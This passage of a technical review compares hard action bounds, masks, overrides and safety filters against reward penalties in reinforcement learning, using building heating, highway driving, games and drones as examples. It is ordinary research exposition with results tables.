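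The trend toward smaller n can't be extrapolated to a real room without checking the room's sensors. With m = 0.075 and n = 0.1, a thermometer that reads 0.1 °C too high would cause the rule to forbid heating at exactly the upper comfort limit, where it should still allow full power.

### Energy, comfort and oscillating power

After training, all of the agents had learned to preheat. The agents with bounds behaved much alike. On the three March days, they waited until late afternoon and then heated at high power to meet the tighter comfort limit at 8 pm. The plain agent started in the early afternoon and changed its power more smoothly.

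| Agent | Reward | Discomfort (degree-hours) | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −0.68 | 1.28 | 5.03 |
| m = 0, n = 1 | −0.69 | 1.18 | 5.38 |
| m = 0, n = 0.5 | −0.89 | 2.23 | 5.54 |
| m = 0, n = 0.25 | −0.60 | 0.65 | 5.46 |

The agents with bounds used 7 to 10% more energy than the plain agent. Two of them kept the room more comfortable, but the one with n = 0.5 used the most energy and caused the most discomfort. These results cover only three days, which is a small sample. Over all 50 test sequences, the n = 0.5 agent's best reward was higher than that of either plain agent.

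Across the whole data set, Di Natale and colleagues found that plain agents tended to use less energy early in training and to leave the comfort band more. A smaller n helped the agents satisfy the comfort limits sooner without much extra energy. The difference between plain agents and agents with the rule reflects the stage of training as well as the rule, because a plain agent's balance between energy and comfort keeps changing as it learns.

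The midday oscillations in heating power did not disappear with training. The reward does not penalize changes in power, so the agent has no direct incentive to avoid the oscillations. An engineer with a valve or compressor that wears out could add such a penalty or limit how much the power can change per step.

### Whether the program clipped the reward-penalty agents

The study compares hard bounds with soft penalties only if the reward-penalty agents were free to break the rule, and Di Natale and colleagues do not state whether they were.

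The formula suggests that the program clipped their actions too, because the penalty depends on the gap between the proposed action and the action applied to the room. Without clipping, these two would differ only by the exploration noise, and the penalty would contain no information about the rule. The researchers also describe the reward penalty as a way to tell an agent that its action has been overridden, and they introduce their own version as the same penalty moved from the actor's loss to the reward.

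However, even the fastest reward-penalty agent took about 100 days to match the on-off controllers, which suggests that these agents' actions were not clipped. Clipping should have given them the same head start that bounds give an untrained agent. The program could have computed the clipped action only for the penalty and then executed the original proposal. Clipping is the more natural reading of the paper, but only the program could confirm it.

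If the program did clip the actions, 12 of the 14 agents had bounds, and the study compares two places to apply a penalty. The other two agents, the plain ones, had neither bounds nor a penalty. In that case, the study can't separate the effect of clipping from that of the penalty, because it has no agent with clipping but no penalty, and none with a reward penalty but no clipping.

Clipping could also have put the reward penalty at a disadvantage, because the replay buffer stores executed actions rather than proposed ones. In a room at 25 °C with m = 0 and n = 1, proposals of 0.4 and 1 would both be stored as −1, with deductions of 9.8 and 20 points. The critic would be trained on one action with two very different rewards, without the proposals that caused them. It would learn that hot rooms are bad, but not that a lower proposal is better. With n = 0.1, the bounds leave a choice only within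 a tenth of a degree, so in almost every state where the rule applies, different proposals would be stored as the same action. That may be why the agent with n = 0.1 failed, though an unlucky run is also possible.

The different values of λ make the comparison harder still. The λ of 100 in the actor's loss is weighed against the critic's slope, while the λ of 10 in the reward is weighed against energy and discomfort, so a fair test would tune each one separately rather than set them equal. Under the printed reward formula, the largest possible deduction, 20 points, equals the discomfort of a room 20 °C outside the band. The reported rewards are on a smaller scale, so the penalty may have weighed even more heavily. A λ of 10 corresponds to w = 5 in the notation of Markgraf and colleagues, whose reward penalty already did badly on the pendulum at w = 2. A smaller λ might have prevented the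 one agent's failure or made the other three faster.

Di Natale's doctoral thesis, *Fusing Pre-existing Knowledge and Machine Learning for Enhanced Building Thermal Modeling* (2024), includes the expert rules among several single-zone case studies that point toward agents learning from scratch in buildings. The 29-day figure is the most encouraging for that goal, but it comes from a simulated room, where the heating always works as the model predicts.

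### Later tests in other buildings

No building study up to late 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with the same bounds and both penalties, but several have tested parts of it.

*Action Masking for Safer Model-Free Building Energy Management* provides the more direct comparison of rules with no rules. It compares two PPO agents that control a building's cooling and battery with the same reward and settings. One of them has a mask that enforces three rules: the agent can't charge a full battery or discharge an empty one, the cooling is off from 10 pm to 5 am, and the cooling must stay on above 26.5 °C. Both agents cost less to run than a rule-based controller, but comfort became significantly worse with the unmasked agent, while the masked agent kept it close to that of the rule-based controller.

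This supports using hard rules without a penalty for breaking them. However, the rules need an order of priority, because at 11 pm in a room at 27 °C, one requires cooling and another forbids it.

#### Projection against penalties over a longer training run

The closest later test is in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* by Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026). They trained PPO agents to set the airflow and reheating in each zone of simulated commercial buildings every five minutes. The agents try to minimize a weighted sum of discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions.

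The first agent learned from this loss alone, with a fixed weight on discomfort. For the second, a Lagrange multiplier raised that weight during training. For the third, a simple thermal model predicted which actions would keep the zone within its comfort band, and the program replaced each action the agent proposed with the nearest of these. These bounds act before a zone leaves its band, unlike the bounds used in the NEST bedroom.

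The table shows the loss per step, in thousandths, on four combinations of building and climate held out from training. The part of the loss due to discomfort is in brackets. The first two rows are averages over three runs, and the last two rows are averages over two.

| Simulated training time | Fixed weight | Lagrange multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
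| 4 years | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 11 years | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 29 years | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The early results resemble those from the bedroom. After six months, discomfort was about 150 times lower with the projection agent than with the other two. The projection agent could work on saving energy while the others were still learning to keep the building comfortable. After four years, its lead in total loss was so small that the individual runs overlapped.

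With further training, the agent with the multiplier overtook the agent with projection, which got worse in both runs from about the twelfth year. Its comfort results stayed excellent, but its energy use and emissions rose. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause, but they suspect that PPO credits the policy's original action for an outcome that the projected action produced.

That suspicion matters for the bedroom because the agent built by Chen and colleagues had bounds but no penalty on the gap between the two actions, so it resembles the agent that Di Natale and colleagues did not test. An actor-loss penalty might have kept the proposals close to the allowed actions and prevented the decline, but nobody has tested this in the buildings Chen and colleagues used. The decline also began too late to show up in a 500-day experiment like the one in the bedroom.

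The fixed weight failed even though it was almost four times the shadow price, which is the energy and carbon cost that the controller saves by accepting one more unit of discomfort. A planning controller with that weight would have kept the building comfortable. The learning agent did not, perhaps because all zones shared one reward and no zone's discomfort stood out. The multiplier eventually raised the weight on discomfort more than fiftyfold in one of the two long runs and sixtyfold in the other. A weight can thus be large enough that the best policy keeps the building comfortable, yet too small for training to find that policy. Chen and colleagues tried only one fixed weight, so a larger one might have closed much of the gap.

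The test also included model predictive control, which gives a scale for judging the differences between learning methods. On hidden test buildings, the best learned policy had a loss of 0.0354. Model predictive control with a hard comfort constraint, using the same kind of thermal model as the projection, had a loss of 0.0119, about a third as much.

#### How much the penalty weight matters

Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) tested weights more thoroughly in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to control a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels, using twelve discomfort weights from 0.02 to 2 and five runs per weight. They compared SAC, DDPG (the algorithm by Lillicrap and colleagues that TD3 builds on) and model predictive control.

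At the lowest weights, the best policy was not to heat at all. Raising the weight from 0.375 to 2 cut the learning agents' discomfort to about a seventh and increased their energy use by only 5 to 9%. Raising it from 2 to 100 cut SAC's discomfort from 13.1 to 3.8 degree-hours over two weeks but increased its energy use by 47%. At a weight of 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use.

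None of the agents had state-dependent action bounds, so the study does not test the expert rule. It does show that one can conclude little from a single weight per method. Sanchez and Cai (2025) describe the same sensitivity to the weight in building control, where a low comfort penalty leads to significant violations and a high one tends to raise costs.

Liebeskind and colleagues also used a penalty similar to the actor-loss penalty for the fixed limits of the heat pump. Their program clips the actor's output to the range from −1 to 1 and evaluates the critic at the clipped value, which leaves no gradient outside the range. They therefore added a squared penalty to the actor's loss for outputs that exceed the range by more than a small tolerance. An automatic search chose penalty weights between 0.1 and 9.5, compared with λ/2 = 50 in the bedroom. The reward scales differ, so this doesn't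 prove that 50 is too high, but it suggests that such a penalty can be useful without dominating the critic.

#### Rules in an occupied house

Some requirements don't belong in this trade-off. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a system that enforces a ventilation requirement outside the agent. The building gets enough fresh air whatever policy the agent has learned, and the designer has one fewer weight to tune.

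In an existing house, the engineer may not be able to bound the heating power. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a test in which the agent could choose only thermostat setpoints, because the researchers had no access to the manufacturer's control logic for the heat pump. With such a system, "Do not heat at 26 °C" would have to become an upper bound on the setpoint, and the heat pump's control logic would still determine how much power to use below it. The gradual ramp from the bedroom would have no direct equivalent, since lowering a setpoint by half a degree can change the power slightly or switch the heating off.

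## The two methods compared in driving, games and other control tasks

Enforcing a rule has often helped more clearly in tasks such as highway driving and strategy games than it did in the bedroom. In the bedroom, breaking a rule makes the occupants slightly too warm, and the episode continues. On a highway, it can cause a crash that ends the episode, and in a strategy game it can waste nearly every move.

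### Highway driving

De Cooman and colleagues trained TD3 agents on their simulated three-lane highway, with ten random seeds per method. Two groups of agents had the speed and position bounds based on braking distances, one with linear rescaling and the other with piecewise linear rescaling. A third group had no bounds and learned only from penalties in the reward. Agents lost points for following too closely, driving too slowly, drifting from the center of their lane and failing to move into a free lane on the right. A collision brought an additional penalty. Each episode lasted 5,000 steps unless the agent crashed.

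The agents with bounds never crashed, even at the start of training, and their performance leveled off after about 200,000 steps, or 40 full episodes. The agents without bounds needed about 800,000 steps. They crashed often at first, still crashed occasionally after long training, and never earned as much reward as the agents with bounds.

However, the agents with bounds also started with much more knowledge, because the braking formula already covers the worst case. The other agents had to learn this from crashes and close calls. The test therefore shows that braking rules are valuable, but not that bounds are the best way to supply them. A fairer comparison would include an agent that loses points whenever it requests a speed above the bound.

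The size of the collision penalty also matters, and De Cooman and colleagues do not report it. If the other penalties keep the reward at or below zero, a small collision penalty could give the agent a higher return for crashing early than for driving badly for 5,000 steps.

### Landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum

The same team used SAC to test bounds on the lunar lander and the pendulum. Without bounds, most of the lander's test flights early in training ended in a crash or far from the landing zone. The bounds on tilt and descent speed prevented most of these failures from the start. Bounds usually shortened training on the lander, but on the pendulum the balancing rules gave only an early advantage.

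One reason is that the pendulum task left little room for improvement, since every agent solved it within 50,000 steps. The lander agents trained for ten times as long. Mistakes also affect learning differently in the two tasks. A lander that keeps crashing collects a lot of data on bad descents and very little on good landings. If the pendulum falls over, the agent can swing it up again in the same episode and keep practicing balancing.

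### Invalid moves in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, varied the share of actions that break the rules in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent sends a worker to collect resources and bring them to a base, earning one point for each pickup and each delivery. At every step, it selects a unit by choosing a square on the map, then chooses what the unit should do. Usually only two squares contain a unit it can command, so a larger share of its choices is invalid on larger maps.

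For some agents, a mask removed the invalid squares. A policy of this kind gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the score of an invalid option with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If four options are equally likely and the mask removes one, each of the others rises from 25% to 33%. (The mask covered the choice of unit and of attack target, so the agent could still send a worker to harvest where there was nothing to harvest.)

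The other agents could choose any square, and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. Huang and Ontañón trained all the agents with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four seeds per setting. The table shows the average points per game.

| Map | Chance that a random square is valid | Mask | Best of the four penalties | Mask removed after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 12.5% | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
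| 10 × 10 | 2% | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 0.8% | 40 | 1 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.35% | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

With the mask, agents solved the smallest map after about 43,000 steps and the largest after about 92,000. With penalties, they solved only the smallest map, and only the penalty of 0.01 worked reliably there. A penalty of 1 left them with no points.

This comparison is fairer than the highway test because both methods supply roughly the same rule. On the larger maps, agents that lost 0.01 or 0.1 points per invalid action learned the rule and almost stopped choosing invalid units, but they still collected very little. Difficulty finding a first reward doesn't fully explain this, since finding one took at most 3.4% of the training time on average. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the largest penalty discouraged exploration. An agent that loses points for most of what it tries can settle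 on a harmless command, such as telling a unit to do nothing.

A mask can also go wrong if the program uses it to choose actions but trains the policy with the unmasked probabilities. On the largest map, agents trained this way needed 49% of the training time to solve the task, compared with 18% for agents trained with a correct mask. The shortcut in the 2024 distributional mask for continuous actions makes the same mistake.

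When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the agents kept 84% of their points on the smallest map and 43% on the two largest. On the largest map they tried to command an invalid unit about 150 times per game, out of at most 200 actions. They still did far better than the agents trained with penalties.

### How training can suppress an action before the agent needs it

*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such failures. Because a neural network uses the same weights in every state, training that makes an action less likely where it is useless can also make it less likely in states the agent has never visited, including those where it is essential.

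Suppose a corridor leads to a staircase, and the agent can walk or descend. Descending does nothing in the corridor but is the only way forward at the staircase. The network represents each state with two numbers, called features, which are (1, 0) for the corridor and (0.8, 0.6) for the staircase. Each action has two weights, and its score is the first feature times the first weight plus the second feature times the second weight. All the weights start at 0, so each action initially has a probability of 50% in both states.

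While the agent is in the corridor, training changes only the first weights, because the second feature is zero there. Suppose training raises the first weight for walking to 3 and lowers the first weight for descending to −3.

| State | Score for walking | Score for descending | Probability of descending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (visited) | 3 | −3 | 0.25% |
| Staircase (not yet visited) | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0.8% |

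When the agent first reaches the staircase, it will descend only about once in 120 steps. If the staircase had the features (0, 1), which do not overlap with the corridor's, the probability of descending would still be 50%.

Zabounidis and colleagues give a general bound for an action a in a state s* that the agent has not yet visited:

π(a | s*) ≤ e^(−K)/n

Here n is the number of actions, and K is how much training has lowered the action's score in s*. In the example, K = 2.4 and n = 2, so the bound is 4.5%, and the actual probability of 0.8% is well below it. The probability falls exponentially with K but not necessarily with the number of updates. Each update lowers the score in proportion to the action's current probability in the visited states, so K grows more slowly as the action becomes rare.

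Their proof also needs a stronger assumption than the one they state, which is that an invalid action is worse than the best valid one. Training lowers an action's score only if the action is worse than the policy's average. Suppose walking is worth 1, an invalid attempt to descend 0, and attacking a strong enemy −10. An agent that picks at random averages −3, so training at first makes the invalid action more likely. A large enough penalty for invalid actions would put them below the average, so the theorem fits agents with penalties better than agents without them.

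An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for staying random, keeps the probability above a guaranteed minimum, but that minimum is far too low to help. With a bonus weight of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, it is e^(−10,000).

The experiments show that suppression can be severe even without a penalty. In Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, an invalid action does nothing. In states where agents could descend, their probability of doing so started at 2.3%, fell below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it was at least 50% throughout. In a corridor game from the MiniHack collection, the probability of opening an adjacent door fell from 9% to below 0.1%.

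In Craftax, agents without a mask had mostly caught up with masked agents after a billion steps. With the most advanced of three networks, agents scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one. With the simplest network, the scores were 26.9 and 30.4. In an easier version of the game, agents with the advanced network did slightly better without the mask, scoring 19.2 compared with 18.9. These gaps are much smaller than the ones in µRTS, where agents trained for only 500,000 steps and had little time to catch up.

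Removing the mask after training was much more harmful in Craftax than in µRTS. The score dropped from 45.6 to −0.9, which means the agents achieved almost nothing before they died. With a mask, a network never has to learn when an action is valid. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore added outputs that predict which actions are valid and trained them to match the true rule. Agents that used these predictions instead of the true mask scored 43.2. The extra training also raised the score with the true mask to 48.8. This approach is useful when the rule depends on information available in a simulator but not in the real system.

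### Overrides combined with a penalty

A penalty can also be added to an override that already blocks forbidden actions. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests the effect of adding one, using five algorithms and ten seeds each on a pendulum and a 2D quadrotor with random disturbances. The override allowed only actions that kept the system in a control invariant set. Agents with the override never broke the safety limits, while agents without it still did so after their performance had leveled off.

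In one version, the agent also lost a fixed amount of reward each time the override changed its action. On the quadrotor, this version had the highest average reward and the fewest overrides, whether the override moved the proposed action to the nearest safe action or replaced it with a random one. It even outperformed the ordinary agents, which could choose any action.

The benchmark also tests whether the agent should learn from its proposals or from the executed actions, and the answer depends on the algorithm and the type of override. On the pendulum, the difference was clearest with continuous PPO and an override that picked the nearest safe action. Agents that learned from executed actions still needed this override in 76% of steps after training, while those that learned from their proposals and the penalty needed it in practically none. When the override picked a random safe action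 instead, the 76% fell to about 1%. PPO is designed for data from its own current policy, and corrected actions don't come from that policy. With TD3, the algorithm used in the room study, both versions did equally well. The pendulum is an easy task, though, and the robotics benchmark described earlier found large differences between similar versions of TD3 under tight limits.

#### A drone that has to cut its corners

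*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) includes agents that have a penalty but no override, which are missing from that benchmark. A simulated drone has to follow a figure eight within five seconds, but the figure extends slightly beyond the drone's position limits, so the drone breaks the limits more when it follows the path more closely.

Before each action, a safety filter uses a model of the drone to predict its motion over the next 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. It checks whether the drone could still reach a region where a simple backup controller can keep it safe. If not, the filter changes the action just enough to make that region reachable.

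Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained two groups of agents with PPO, using five seeds per setting. The first group trained with the filter and received a penalty of α times the squared size of each correction, the same kind of reward penalty as in the room study. These agents also started every episode in a state from which the drone could stay within its limits. The second group trained without the filter and received a fixed penalty β for every step outside the limits. The researchers then tested every agent with and without the filter. The highest possible return is 250.

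| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

The filter made training much safer. The remaining 0.22% arises because the researchers softened the limits so that the filter could always find a solution. The filter made little difference to the final return. With the filter on during testing, the best agent trained with it scored only 3.8 points more than the best agent trained with β, while results within each group varied by about 14 points.

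With a small correction penalty (α = 1), the agent remained dependent on the filter, and its return collapsed when the researchers switched the filter off. With α = 10, the return did not change. However, every agent broke the limits without the filter, so the filter was still needed even with a strong penalty.

The fastest agent trained with the filter reached a return of 200 in 1.8 times fewer steps than the fastest agent without it. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the agent with the filter needed nearly three times as much computing time. The trade-off is worthwhile when limiting the number of steps matters more than limiting computing time, as it does on a real drone. The filter accounts for only part of the faster learning, because starting from safe states also sped it up considerably.

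Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then trained agents in a more realistic simulation and flew them on a real drone, always with the filter on. Out of a possible 375 points, agents trained without filter or penalty scored 263.5, those trained with a simple penalty for breaking the limits (β = 1) scored 311.7, and those trained with the filter and α = 1 scored 316.1. The simple penalty therefore achieved most of the improvement, as long as the filter protected the drone in flight.

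These results fit a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) that a safety filter does not lower the performance an agent eventually reaches if the filter is permissive enough. In the paper's experiments, SAC agents with a filter did as well as unrestricted ones, and sometimes better. How much the filter sped up learning depended on the task, with a smaller gain on the Goal task than on the Circle task.

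The table lists the main results of the comparisons in driving, games and flight. In cells with two entries, the first is for the agents with the enforced rule.

| Task | Expert knowledge | Methods compared | Violations | Learning speed | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Braking distances | Bounds; penalties only | No crashes; crashes throughout training | 200,000 steps; 800,000 steps | Higher with bounds |
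| Lunar lander | Limits on tilt and descent speed | Bounds; no bounds | Far fewer failed landings with bounds | Faster with two of three rescaling functions | No difference reported |
| Pendulum, balancing | When to brake and push back near the top | Bounds; no bounds | Not applicable | Head start, but no earlier finish | All solved the task |
| µRTS, 24 × 24 map | Which units can act | Mask; penalty of 0.01 | No invalid units chosen; almost none by the end | 92,000 steps; not solved | 40; 0.5 |
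| Craftax, most advanced network | When each action is possible | Mask; no mask | No invalid actions; over 85% of early actions invalid | Suppression delayed learning without a mask | 45.6; 43.9 |
| 2D quadrotor | Set of recoverable states | Override, with or without a penalty; no override | None; some even after training | Similar or faster with override | Highest with override and penalty |
| Simulated drone | Flight model and limits | Filter with α = 1; β = 0.1 | 0.22%; 67% of training steps | 1.8 times fewer steps for the fastest agent with a filter | 214.1; 210.3 |
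| Real drone | Flight model and limits | Filter with α = 1; β = 1 | 6.3%; 14.3% of training steps, in simulation | Not reported | 316.1; 311.7 |
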